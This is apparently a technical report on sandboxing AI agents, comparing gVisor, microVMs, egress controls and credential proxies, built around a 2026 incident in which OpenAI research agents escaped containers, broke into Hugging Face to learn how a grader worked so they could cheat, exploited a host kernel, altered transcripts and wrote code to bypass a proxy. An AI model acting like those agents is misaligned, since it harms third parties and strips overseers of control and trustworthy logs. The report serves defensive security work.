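The accounts agree that Modal's platform was not compromised. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* says that the attacker's code ran inside the customer's own container and did not affect other customers. In Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal's technology chief attributes the break-in to a vulnerability in the customer's code. OpenAI also reports no compromise of the platform.

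This may have been a success for gVisor, but neither OpenAI's report nor Modal's statement names the type of sandbox this customer used. Modal's security page confirms that the company uses gVisor, and its *VM Sandboxes* explains that customers can choose a full virtual machine instead. gVisor is the more likely of the two because the virtual machine option was still at an early test stage around June 2026, according to Modal's *Product updates*.

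The agents may not have tested the isolation much either. They were trying to get a computer with internet access, and the application gave them one. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe an attempt to break out of the container. Modal's isolation kept the agents away from its other customers, but it did not protect Hugging Face, because the container could still make outgoing connections.

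### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

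OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that they sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of the attackers seem to have hoped to learn how the grader worked so they could cheat, because many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

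The message board made each weakness more serious because when one agent found a credential or a working exploit, hundreds of others could soon use it. An estimate of what a single agent can reach will therefore be too low if agents can share what they find through a permitted service.

### How far the evidence goes

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

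Wijk and colleagues' figures for the message board are fairly solid. They matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their collection of about 1,300 transcripts. But the transcripts were too long for three people to read in full, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the analysis. They caught it making errors and cannot rule out that it misled them. The figure of 700 attackers and the conclusions about motives depend on its classifications.

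OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the events of 19 July, and the investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. This matters for comparing boundaries because the evidence that outbound controls stopped an agent with root access, and the account of the later kernel exploit, come from OpenAI. The company says it engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings.

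The agents were also unusual. In later tests, OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. An ordinary coding agent would probably be much less likely to try, so the incident is better evidence of what happens when a capable agent tries to compromise infrastructure than of how often agents try.

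### The kernel exploit of 19 July

On 19 July, six days after the last major attack on Hugging Face, agents escaped from one of the package proxy's containers. They noticed that the host's Linux kernel had a recently published flaw, adapted a public exploit and became root on the host.

According to a security notice from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the flaw is in Linux's networking code and the first proof of concept dates from 4 July. Most affected versions of Linux had patches by the time of the notice. As with Copy Fail, exploiting the flaw took only a public exploit and an unpatched host.

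Agents then spread through connected systems and gained administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster. It is hard to tell how much of the day's damage depended on the kernel exploit. At 14:43 UTC, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 secrets from the company's cloud service for storing passwords and keys. The timeline records root access on the host more than an hour later. The agents had taken tokens from a compromised worker machine before reading the secrets, but the report does not explain how they got into that machine.

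In a separate run the same day, agents based on a different model regained administrator rights over the proxy. They used keys and code that earlier agents had left in its cache.

OpenAI says its agents' attacks on its own infrastructure did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What gVisor would have changed

The answers in this table are inferences from how gVisor works, not test results. Each assumes that gVisor had been sandboxing the container in question.

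| Step | Would gVisor have stopped it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving messages on the package proxy | No | The agents used connections and permissions that OpenAI had given them |
| Reaching the internet through the proxy | No | The flaws were in the proxy's own code |
| Escaping from a container to its virtual machine on 9 July | Unclear | Neither report explains the method or names the container runtime |
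| Taking over the application on Modal | No | The application ran code from anyone who sent it |
| Exploiting the host kernel on 19 July | Quite possibly | gVisor normally handles a program's network calls itself |

To block the kernel exploit, OpenAI would have had to run both the package proxy and the agents' containers in gVisor. Google Cloud lists caches and proxies among the programs that suit its gVisor sandbox, so this would not have been unusual.

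The closest parallel to the July flaw is the 2020 flaw that Voznika describes. Both were in Linux's networking code and let a program corrupt the kernel's memory. Programs inside gVisor could not reach the 2020 flaw.

The parallel does not prove that gVisor would have stopped the agents. The host kernel still processes packets that leave a gVisor sandbox, so an exploit might reach some kernel flaws that way. An operator might also have switched to the host's network stack to speed up a busy package proxy, which would have removed much of the protection. The agents had found several unknown flaws in Artifactory and might have looked for one in the Sentry too.

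Even if gVisor had blocked the kernel exploit, the agents would have kept their administrator rights over the proxy and everything the proxy could contact. The break-in at Hugging Face would still have happened, because it was over before the exploit.

### A network failure or a container failure

Docker's *17,600 Actions* attributes the failure to the design of the network and its services: "The permitted service was the escape path." Docker reached this conclusion although it sells microVM sandboxes and so had a commercial reason to blame the containers. The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* and GitLab's advice on internal services are both consistent with Docker's explanation.

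Others see the incident as a sign that container isolation was too weak. In iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a Linux container specialist concludes that "Containers don't contain" because of kernel flaws, and also names limited network access as a concern. Edera's *CYA* objects to the assumption that programs can safely share a kernel.

Edera, which sells a product that gives each program its own kernel, says the product would have confined the attack on the package proxy to where it began. That is plausible for an attempt to take over the host. But the product would not have kept the agents off the internet, because they got there through the proxy's own connection.

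Container escapes and network access explain different parts of the damage. The agents were on the internet by 8 July, a day before the first recorded escape from a container, and they lost their access to Hugging Face six days before the kernel exploit. OpenAI would have had to close the route through the package proxy to protect Hugging Face. A stronger container might have kept the agents off one of OpenAI's own hosts on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI addressed both problems by requiring microVMs for these research workloads and initially denying them all outbound access.

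## Whether one kind of protection can replace the other

After the July incident, OpenAI both strengthened its sandboxes and cut off their outbound network access. An operator with less time or money may want to do only one of these at first, and that one would then have to make up for the weakness of the other.

### Red Hat's three pods

Geiger's test for Red Hat, which the company published on 23 July 2026, compared both options. Geiger ran the same coding agent in three Kubernetes pods, with the same container image and the same model. Only the protection differed:

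- The first pod ran in a Kata microVM, with no filter on outgoing traffic.
- The second was an ordinary container under NVIDIA's OpenShell, with a policy that allowed connections to the model server and nothing else.
- The third ran OpenShell inside a Kata microVM.

The first attack, a leak, was based on Microsoft research in which instructions hidden in a proposed code change trick an agent into giving away secrets. Geiger assumed that the model would obey such instructions, so the test ran the harmful command directly in each pod. The command collected secrets from the agent's environment and tried to send them to a server elsewhere in the cluster. The secrets left the pod that had only a microVM. In the other two, OpenShell's proxy refused the connection because the server was not on its allowlist.

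The second attack used Copy Fail to change a few letters in a harmless text file. Ordinary containers started from the same image share one copy of its files in the host's memory, so a change made through this flaw can spread from one container to another. To check for this, Geiger started a new container from the same image on the same machine and read the file there.

| Attack | MicroVM only | Egress policy only | Both |
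|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets to an unapproved server | Secrets leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Changing a shared file through Copy Fail | Blocked | Change spread to another container | Blocked |

Neither protection could replace the other. The article's title mentions benchmark data, but the article gives no figures for speed, memory use or financial cost, so the overhead of the second layer is unknown. Geiger notes only that the agent and its image needed no changes.

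Two attacks on one cluster are also too few to show how often either layer would stop an attack, and both were fairly easy cases. The leak went to a server the policy did not allow, and a leak through an approved service, like the one in Cowork, would have been harder to stop.

Copy Fail failed inside the microVM because of how Kata shares files with the guest. The attacker never gained control of the guest kernel, so the test doesn't show how well the microVM would contain an attacker who did. An agent that keeps trying may get further. In Dinaburg's trial, a model that worked for hours escaped from a conventional virtual machine three times, even after updates to the host.

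The ordinary container might have stopped the attack with different settings. Geiger argues that a system call filter could not block the vulnerable part of the kernel without breaking legitimate programs, but Docker has since started blocking that part by default. Red Hat sells the microVM product in the test, but it published the scripts so others can repeat the test.

### Keeping the rules out of the agent's control

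Geiger ran the two attacks separately, but a real attacker could combine them. In the third pod, OpenShell ran inside the microVM with the agent. An agent that took over the guest kernel might therefore disable OpenShell's network policy and then send out the secrets, even though the host would be safe.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each agent two virtual machines. The agent runs in one, which has no network card or disk that it can use independently. It has to send every file and network request to the other, where OpenShell checks the request against the operator's rules, adds any credentials and keeps a log. Processor features protect the second machine's memory from the agent and the host. The rules should therefore still apply if the agent takes over its own kernel. If it finds another route to the network, it still won't have the credentials.

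The researchers, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, built a prototype on a small Arm development board. They compared it with OpenShell in a single virtual machine, running each of 12 tasks six times. The average time per task rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or about 7%. Work on the local machine slowed by 33%, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Adding a tamper-evident log raised the average to 95 seconds. These figures are approximate because the board lacks the processor features that the design needs.

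The evaluation covers whether the prototype works and how fast it runs, while the case for its security comes from the design. Abdollahi and colleagues also exclude misuse of services the agent is allowed to contact, so the design would not necessarily prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

How far network rules can make up for weak isolation also depends on where the operator enforces them. In July, OpenAI's outbound controls stopped an agent from connecting directly to the internet even though it had root access to its virtual machine. If the company in the invented case gave its agent a disposable machine and enforced the allowlist outside that machine, a kernel exploit would gain the agent very little, because the machine would contain only the repository and secrets the agent already had. On a shared machine, the exploit could also expose other agents' tokens.

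Strict network rules can therefore replace some isolation, provided that escaping the sandbox gives access to nothing valuable. A disposable machine is usually a rented virtual machine, so the company would still depend on its cloud provider's isolation. Isolation can't replace network rules, as the leak from Geiger's first pod showed.

### Nine agents at a healthcare company

Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes an attempt to combine these protections at a healthcare technology company. The company ran nine agents on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. Its subsidiaries serve large hospital networks, so a leak could expose patients' records. The design has four layers:

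1. gVisor separates each agent's container from the host kernel.
2. A credential proxy in a neighbouring container holds the secrets and adds them to approved requests.
3. Network policies limit each type of agent to a short list of destinations.
4. Labels in the prompt separate verified information about a message's sender from text that the model should not trust.

Maiti considers the labels the weakest layer because they depend on the model following instructions.

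The paper describes the architecture as "developed and deployed" and reports results from 90 days. However, its dated events cover only 36 days, from 3 February to 11 March 2026, and a later section calls the four-layer design the "current migration target". During those 36 days, the company used three versions of an ordinary virtual machine image, adding a firewall in the second and better network logging in the third. None of the three had gVisor, a credential proxy or a separate allowlist for each agent. The results therefore describe the agents before the company had most of the protections in the four-layer design.

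The clearest findings come from an audit on 11 March, which the company assigned to another AI agent. It found four serious problems on three of the nine machines:

- One agent's startup file contained 12 credentials.
- Another agent's startup file contained a key for the cloud service that ran the model.
- On two machines, any program could read the file in which the agent stored its credentials.

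The company fixed all four that day, though four less serious problems remained open. The other six machines had only minor problems or none. gVisor would not have fixed any of the serious problems, because an agent in gVisor can still read its own startup file. A credential proxy would have removed the secrets from the agents' machines, so this company had good reason to start with one.

gVisor's cost was small by comparison with the rest of the agent's work. Maiti reports that it added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files in sequence was 20–40% slower, but the agents spent little of their time doing that. Maiti doesn't explain how the company took these measurements.

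Maiti compares the design with 11 case studies from other researchers' two-week test of OpenClaw agents and counts nine as directly mitigated. The claims about preventing attacks are expectations, because Maiti reports no attempt to repeat the attacks against the design. In one of the nine cases, agents helped each other solve a problem, which needed no defence.

Some of the other matches are optimistic. For example, Maiti expects the allowlist to help when someone tricks an agent into disclosing private email, but the allowlist for operations agents includes Slack and Telegram, through which an agent could disclose the same information. The audit agent is another weak point, as Maiti acknowledges, because it can log in to all nine machines. An attacker who controlled it could reach them all without escaping a sandbox.

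The layers are also not fully independent. The agent and its credential proxy communicate over a connection internal to their pod, and containers in a gVisor pod share a Sentry. An agent that took over the Sentry could probably read the proxy's secrets. Moving the proxy to a separate pod would prevent this.

### Five threats and five protections

The table combines these results with the designs and incidents from earlier sections. Each cell shows whether the protection, used alone, stops the threat. "Tested" means someone deliberately tried an attack of this kind. "Documented" means the answer comes from a developer's description or an account of an incident, and "inferred" means it follows from how the protection works.

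| Threat | Ordinary container | gVisor | MicroVM | Egress control | Credential proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel exploit | Sometimes (tested) | Usually (documented) | Usually (tested on Copy Fail) | No (tested) | No (inferred) |
| Attack on a permitted service | No (documented) | No (documented) | No (inferred) | No (documented) | No (inferred) |
| Misuse of a valid credential | No (inferred) | No (documented) | No (inferred) | Partly (inferred) | Partly (documented) |
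| Data sent to an allowed destination | No (inferred) | No (documented) | No (tested) | Partly (documented) | Partly (tested) |
| Damage to a writable file | No (tested) | No (inferred) | No (documented) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |

The answer for gVisor and kernel exploits relies on the record of Linux flaws that gVisor's developers compiled. The answer for microVMs and allowed destinations relies on Geiger's first pod, where no rule forbade any destination.

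Egress control helps protect credentials only when the allowlist excludes the service that accepts them. In the invented case, it excludes the service for the cloud key but not the one for the Git token. A credential proxy would keep the agent from copying the Git token and using it elsewhere, but the agent could still change any of the 40 repositories through the proxy unless the proxy also checked which repository each request was for.

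Egress control helps against leaks to an allowed destination only if it checks more than the address, as the proxy that Anthropic added to Cowork does. A credential proxy protects the secrets it holds but no other data. *Tracekit Box* reports a scripted check in which such a proxy added a secret to a properly formed request, and another in which it blocked an attempt to send the secret's placeholder in a different part of the request.

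Credential proxies can have flaws too. Tracekit Box's developer fed it unusual inputs, found a flaw that could have sent a real credential to the wrong site, and fixed it.

None of the five protections stops an agent from damaging files it has permission to change. In one test in TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* (September 2026), an agent with root access in a Docker container wiped the container's entire file system. The host was unharmed, which is all the container could guarantee. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised agent in Cowork's virtual machine could damage the folder the user shared with it. The operator has to limit such damage by choosing which files to share and whether the agent may change or delete them.

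### Few tests use a capable agent

Most of the tests behind the table used fixed scripts. A script tries one attack and stops, while an agent can study why an attempt failed and try another. For example, Tracekit Box passed all 13 of its main scripted checks, but its developer says nobody has yet put a capable agent inside and told it to escape.

TNG Technology Consulting tested four sandboxes with real agents, using models such as Claude Opus and Sonnet. It gave the agents a fake project containing secret keys, placed more fake secrets outside the project folder, and told them to break the sandboxes' rules in six ways. None of the sandboxes blocked everything. Claude Code's built-in sandbox protected well against writes outside the project, but an agent inside it sent the entire file of keys to an outside server. Anthropic says this sandbox denies network access by default, so the result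 may depend on the settings.

The company developed two of the four sandboxes itself, and it doesn't report how long the agents worked or how many attempts they made. The test covered tools on a developer's computer, while a company's deployment would include package proxies, code servers and other agents, any of which might provide a way around the sandbox.

The July incident lasted long enough and involved enough services to show how such weaknesses combine, but it was not a planned test. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes a planned test in which the company's strongest models attacked its strengthened containment at scale. They found problems in both kinds of protection, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

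## Limiting files and credentials

OpenAI's planned test revealed ways out of hardened virtual machines, so an operator can't rely on any sandbox to prevent escape. The operator also decides which files to put in the sandbox and which secrets to keep outside it, and those decisions matter whether the sandbox is gVisor, a microVM or an ordinary container.

### Sharing only what the task needs

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for companies that run its agents, recommends mounting only the folders a task requires and making them read-only where possible. A read-only mount is enough for an agent that reviews code or answers questions about it. An agent that repairs code has to write somewhere, and for this Claude Cowork has a middle setting that lets the agent edit files but not delete them. This prevents accidental deletion, but the agent can still ruin a file by overwriting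 it.

A shared folder may also contain a symbolic link, a file that points to another location on the computer. Anthropic advises developers to follow each link before checking whether the destination is inside the permitted folder. If the software checks the path before following the link, the link can take the agent outside the folder.

What an agent can read matters as much as what it can change. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code's built-in sandbox limits writes to the project folder but by default lets commands read almost the entire computer, which may include keys in the user's home folder. Users can block reads of the home folder except for the project.

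The project folder may also hold secrets. Anthropic's deployment guide lists ten kinds of files to remove before sharing a folder, including files that contain database passwords, private keys and package registry tokens. It suggests copying only the source files the agent needs.

*Tracekit Box* describes a system, released by Cygnux Labs in October 2026, that automates this step. The system runs each job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card, and everything that enters or leaves passes through a program on the host. This program builds the agent's workspace by copying the project's current files, leaving out the Git history, any files that Git ignores, and files whose names suggest credentials. It also refuses to start a job if a file contains the value of a secret that the operator has registered. An unregistered password in a file with an ordinary name would still get through.

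### Disposable copies

An agent that works on a copy cannot damage the original, even if it deletes everything it can write to. The simplest kind of copy exists only in the container's memory and disappears when the container stops.

An overlay lets the agent edit the project's files as usual but stores every change in a separate layer, leaving the originals untouched. The operator can then inspect the layer, apply it or discard it. Tracekit Box does this by keeping the project on a read-only disk and writing changes to a second disk that starts empty, so the second disk holds exactly what the job changed.

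Discarding the copy doesn't undo what the agent did elsewhere, such as deleting a database through an API. It also helps less if the agent keeps notes between sessions. Anthropic warns that malicious instructions in an agent's memory or standing instruction files load again each time the agent starts. If those files are stored outside the disposable copy, discarding the copy doesn't remove the instructions.

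### Checking what comes out

Most agent work is useful only if it leaves the sandbox. Cohen and colleagues showed that a trusted program outside it may then run a file the agent wrote. Some of these programs act without a deliberate command from the user. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* mentions an editor extension that looks for a copy of Python in the project and a Git tool that scans the folder.

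Coding agents can have the same flaw as code editors. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the most direct case, it ran a command from the project's settings at startup. Anthropic now delays reading such settings until the user has agreed.

Tracekit Box returns the agent's changes as a patch, a list of edits to each file, and checks the patch before changing the operator's copy of the project:

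- It compares its own reading of the patch with Git's, in case the two disagree about which files would change.
- It requires explicit consent for changes to files that steer other programs, such as build instructions, editor tasks and Git settings.
- It asks a separate policy program, which the agent cannot contact, to approve every file.
- It confirms that the originals have not changed in the meantime, and only then starts writing.

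If a write fails partway through, Tracekit Box reports which files it has already changed but does not restore them.

These checks work best on files with a known special purpose. A harmful line in an ordinary test looks like any other code, and it takes effect when a build machine runs the test. A reviewer may miss it, so the machine that runs code the agent wrote should have nothing worth stealing. The example workflow for Tracekit Box splits the work into three jobs. The first runs the agent in its microVM. The second runs the code the agent wrote, with no secrets present. The third can update the repository but never runs its code.

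### A request through a credential proxy

Removing credential files from the workspace creates a problem, because the agent may need some of those credentials for its job. Anthropic recommends keeping the secret in a proxy outside the sandbox, which adds it to the agent's requests. Suppose an agent wants to read the comments on a proposed code change, and the Git server requires a token:

1. The agent sends the request without the token. In Tracekit Box, it uses a placeholder, a random string that means nothing to the Git server.
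2. The proxy checks the destination. Tracekit Box ties each secret to exact server names and to one field of the request. If the placeholder appears in another field, or in a request to another server that the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request.
3. The proxy checks the action, if the operator has set rules for it. Tracekit Box has no such rules and leaves this to the server.
4. The proxy puts the real token in place of the placeholder and sends the request to the Git server.
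5. The proxy filters the reply. If the server has repeated the token, in plain text or in one of several common encodings, Tracekit Box blanks it out before the agent sees it.

The agent gets its comments, and the token has never been inside the sandbox.

A proxy cannot add a token to a request it cannot read, and most requests travel over HTTPS, which hides their contents from anything between the sender and the server. The operator has to install a certificate in the sandbox so that programs accept the proxy in place of the real server. The proxy can then decrypt each request, add the token and encrypt it again. Some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly, so the sandbox should block all traffic that doesn't go through the proxy.

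Anthropic's guide also describes a way to avoid the decryption. The operator gives the agent a tool, such as one for Git commands, that passes each command to a program outside the sandbox. That program logs in to the server for the agent. This approach is simpler to secure, but someone has to build a tool for each service.

Anthropic uses a proxy for Claude Code sessions that run on its cloud machines. According to Anthropic, the user's GitHub credential never enters the session's virtual machine. The machine holds a credential that is valid only for that session, and the proxy exchanges it for the real one. The proxy also rejects attempts to delete a branch (a separate line of work in a repository) or to push anything other than a branch.

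The choice of branch is less tightly controlled. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which announced the service, gave the example of a proxy that lets the agent push only to one configured branch. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the branches an agent can push to depend on the repository's GitHub rules. The agent can bypass any rule that the user who connected the account can bypass, so an administrator's account is a poor choice for an agent.

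### What the tests of Tracekit Box cover

The 13 scripted checks of Tracekit Box took 28.5 seconds, including the time to download an image and start the microVM. Much of that time was deliberate waiting, so the total is a poor measure of speed. The paper does not measure how much the proxy slows each request.

Its fifteen tests with unusual inputs are more informative. They found nine flaws, all since fixed, six of them in the network proxy. One of those six could have sent a credential to the wrong site. Three others were failures to filter replies completely, which could have shown the agent all or part of a secret. In one of those three, the text that replaced a secret could combine with the characters around it to spell the secret again. Filtering replies is evidently hard to get right, but a simpler proxy that forwards them unchanged would not remove any secrets they contain.

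The system has several stated limits:

- For most encrypted connections that don't involve a registered secret, the proxy sees only the server's name and port.
- It records each command that the operator starts but not the further commands that the agent runs inside the microVM.
- It does not yet use Firecracker's jailer, so an attacker who took over the virtual machine monitor would face fewer restrictions.
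- Its signed log proves less than it might. In every published run, the signing program used the same account as the rest of the system on the host, so another program under that account could have forged entries. The agent could not have done so from inside the microVM.

The paper's one author, Bravish Ghosh, developed the system and also reports the tests.

### Credentials that the surroundings supply

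Even if an operator removes every secret from the agent's files, the agent may still be able to obtain credentials, because cloud machines and Kubernetes provide them by default.

One source of credentials is the cloud metadata service, which the flaw in GKE exposed. SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* notes that pods on Amazon's, Microsoft's, Google's and DigitalOcean's clouds can normally contact this service and may obtain the credentials of the machine they run on. AWS's *Identity and Access Management* states that in Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, those credentials can let any pod on the machine change its network interfaces or download the company's container images.

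AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* describes two ways to keep pods from getting the machine's credentials from the instance metadata service. A network policy can stop pods from contacting the service, or the operator can require the newer version of the service and limit its replies to one network hop. A program running directly on the machine is one hop away, while a pod is normally two. Some of Amazon's standard setup tools raise the limit to two, so operators should check it. The hop limit doesn't block a pod that uses the host's network directly, which is another reason to avoid that setting.

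AWS advises against turning off the metadata service altogether, because parts of the machine's own software need it. SUSE recommends giving the machine's credentials as few permissions as possible, to limit what a pod can do if it obtains them. The GKE flaw showed that a block on access to the metadata service can fail, so operators should test the block from inside a sandbox.

Every Kubernetes pod has a service account, an identity for programs, and Kubernetes normally places a token for that account in the pod as a file. A program in the pod can use the token to send requests to the system that controls the cluster. The cluster's rules determine what the token permits, but an agent that fixes tests doesn't need it.

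Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* explains how to turn off the automatic mounting of service account tokens, either for the service account or for one pod. The pod's own setting takes precedence, so the agent must not be able to write pod configurations. Since version 1.22, the mounted tokens expire after a limited time, and they also stop working soon after Kubernetes deletes the pod. Administrators can still create tokens that never expire, and some older clusters may have them.

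### Limiting the access behind the secret

A credential proxy prevents an agent from stealing a secret but not from misusing the access it gives. If the agent at PocketOS had used a proxy that forwarded any request to Railway, the proxy would have added the token to the deletion request and Railway would have deleted the database. A proxy helps here only if it checks the action or if the credential doesn't allow the deletion.

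The safest credential permits only what the task requires. An agent that only needs to read data, for example, should have a read-only token. Anthropic observes that companies can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data.

Credentials should also expire quickly. For example, Kubernetes can issue a token that lasts two hours and that only one named service should accept. These restrictions limit what a thief can do with the token later, but they do little against misuse during the job, such as the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

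Each run should have its own identity. In the July incident, many agents shared one credential for the package proxy, so OpenAI could not revoke one agent's access without affecting the rest. A Kubernetes example for its Agent Sandbox project gives each sandbox its own service account and permissions. In Cowork, each session gets a token with reduced permissions, which Anthropic or the user's company can presumably revoke without logging the user out. Separate identities also make it easier to trace a suspicious request in the logs to a single run.

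A person should approve some serious actions before the agent takes them, such as deleting data or merging code into the main version of a product. These requests have to be rare, because Anthropic found that Claude Code users paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew. Adding a sandbox, which let the agent run routine commands without permission, reduced the number of prompts by 84%. Anthropic has also tried having a model review actions instead of the user. The model blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of the actions in which an agent oversteps its task, so it can't replace a person for the most serious actions.

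Where the approval takes place also matters. If an agent in Tracekit Box tries to contact a server that is not on the list, the connection waits up to two minutes for someone on the host to approve it. Nothing inside the microVM can give that approval. A Git server rule that requires a second person to approve each merge works similarly, provided the agent's account cannot bypass it.

### The running example after these changes

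The invented company can now redesign its agent's files and secrets.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Project files | The agent reads and writes the repository itself | The agent works on a disposable copy without credential files |
| Finished work | Changes go directly into the repository | The agent pushes one branch, and a developer reviews it before merging |
| Git token | In the sandbox, opens 40 repositories | In a proxy outside the sandbox, opens one repository and expires after the job |
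| Cloud key | In the agent's home folder | Not available to the agent |
| Metadata service and Kubernetes token | Available unless someone has blocked them | Blocked and turned off |

The proxy runs in a separate sandbox so that it doesn't share a Sentry with the agent. It can also hold the model API key. The company's build machines test the agent's branch without any secrets until a developer has reviewed it.

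The redesign takes some work to maintain. If the project uses code from a second private repository, the build will fail until someone adds read access to that repository. If a test needs cloud access, the company should create a separate test account with temporary credentials rather than bring back the old key.

The agent's token no longer gives it access to the other 39 repositories, and even if the agent took over the package proxy, it would have no cloud key to use. It could still push a harmful change that the reviewer misses and send this repository's code to any service it can contact.

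## Limiting network paths and services

The hypothetical company has moved its agent's secrets to a proxy, but the agent can still send the repository's code to any service it can reach. Network rules outside gVisor have to limit this. They can block all network access, or allow some traffic and inspect it more or less closely.

### From no network to reading every request

The strongest control is to give the sandbox no network. According to Anthropic, name lookups and direct connections to other machines both fail in such a container. This works well when the harness runs outside the sandbox and only the agent's commands run inside, because only the harness has to contact the model. If a program inside needs to reach another machine, the operator can share one socket that leads to a proxy on the host, which becomes the sandbox's only route to the network.

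Operators should check that the network is really off. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) lists several ways network limits have failed. In one, code could send data out of an otherwise disconnected sandbox through a name-lookup service that was still available. Tuttle writes for Vercel, which sells microVM sandboxes with a built-in firewall.

Most agents need some connections, so the usual starting point is to block all destinations except those on an allowlist. The simplest way to enforce the list is a firewall that checks the address on each packet. This works for every kind of traffic and suits private networks, where addresses rarely change. It is less precise on the public internet, where one address may serve many unrelated sites and a site's address may change without notice. The blocking of unlisted destinations also needs testing, since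 another failure on Tuttle's list is an empty allowlist that permits everything.

A proxy can check the destination's name instead. Most web traffic is encrypted, but a program normally sends the server's name before the encryption starts. If the name is on the allowlist, the proxy forwards the rest of the connection without decrypting it. The proxy can therefore determine which server the agent contacted, when, and roughly how much data it sent, but not what the data was, which account received it, or whether the agent was downloading or deleting a file.

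Anthropic's open-source sandbox software works this way by default. According to its documentation, the proxy accepts the server name supplied by the program inside the sandbox without verifying it, so hostile code may be able to reach servers that are not on the allowlist. For operators who need a stronger guarantee, Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts traffic.

A decrypting proxy can read the whole request, including the action, the account and the content, so it can allow downloads from a server but refuse uploads to it, or accept requests only from the company's own account. Vercel's firewall decrypts traffic only for destinations where the customer has set such rules. Customers can also route those requests through their own proxy, for example to remove sensitive fields or scan packages.

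Even this proxy can't determine why an agent is making a permitted request, and it can't read data that the agent encrypted before sending. It also handles hostile input while holding secrets, so a bug in it can do more damage than a bug in a simple firewall.

These controls work best together. For agents in the cloud, Anthropic recommends a private network with no internet gateway and a firewall that blocks everything except the route to a proxy. The proxy can check most destinations by name and decrypt requests to the few where the account or action matters.

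### Keeping the rules and logs out of reach

An agent may try to get around its proxy. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a research model that did this after its sandbox's proxy failed. The operator therefore has to block other routes with rules that an agent with root access in the sandbox cannot change. Vercel's firewall, for example, runs on the host, outside the microVM, and redirects connections to itself whether or not a program is set up to use it.

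An agent can still change rules outside the sandbox if it can obtain the credentials to do so. On 19 July, agents that had stolen credentials from OpenAI's systems created public load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines. OpenAI says this may have exposed part of its research infrastructure. The agents could open a new path with the cloud provider's own controls, so they did not need to defeat a firewall. No agent's machine, and no service the agent uses, should therefore be able to log in to the account that manages the network.

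Logs need the same separation, since some agents in the July incident altered transcripts they could reach. A proxy outside the sandbox keeps its own record of the traffic passing through it. If the proxy checks only hostnames, that record can show that an agent contacted the Git server, but not what the agent changed there.

### Airlock's network path and its costs

Airlock, a November 2026 design, applies this separation most strictly by giving each agent two virtual machines. A small program in the agent's machine intercepts each attempt to open a connection and passes it to the second machine. Disabling this program does not give the agent network access, because only the second machine can open connections.

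The second machine also copies its log to an append-only service on other computers. A new encrypted web connection does not open until that service has confirmed the record of it, so an attacker who later took over the second machine could not erase that record. File operations do not wait for confirmation, so the attacker might erase the records of the last few seconds of file activity.

Abdollahi and colleagues found that waiting for the log adds 259 milliseconds to each new connection. A typical task opened about 15 connections, so the wait added 3.8 seconds per task. The table gives other overheads, measured without the log and relative to running the same software in one virtual machine.

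| Measurement | Result with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Exchanging 64-byte messages | 12% less time |
| Exchanging 256-kilobyte messages | 118% more time |
| Transferring data in bulk between the two machines | 51–70% slower |
| Reading and writing the disk directly | Up to 14% slower |
| Small writes, each saved to disk before the next | 35% slower |
| Local work in network-heavy tasks | 57% more time |
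| Network-heavy tasks as a whole | 9% more time |

The drop in bulk transfer speed is less serious than it looks, because even the slowest result, 4.1 gigabits per second, was faster than the test board's 2.5-gigabit network card. The 57% figure is also somewhat misleading, because the agent happened to take more steps in the Airlock runs. Local work took 32% longer per step.

Availability is a bigger obstacle than speed. No processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues wrote, and they leave versions for Intel and AMD processors to future work. Until supported hardware is available, an ordinary firewall on the host or in the cloud network provides much of the benefit, as long as the agent cannot take over the host.

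### Treating permitted services as targets

The July incident showed how much can depend on one permitted service, so operators should secure such services as carefully as the sandbox itself.

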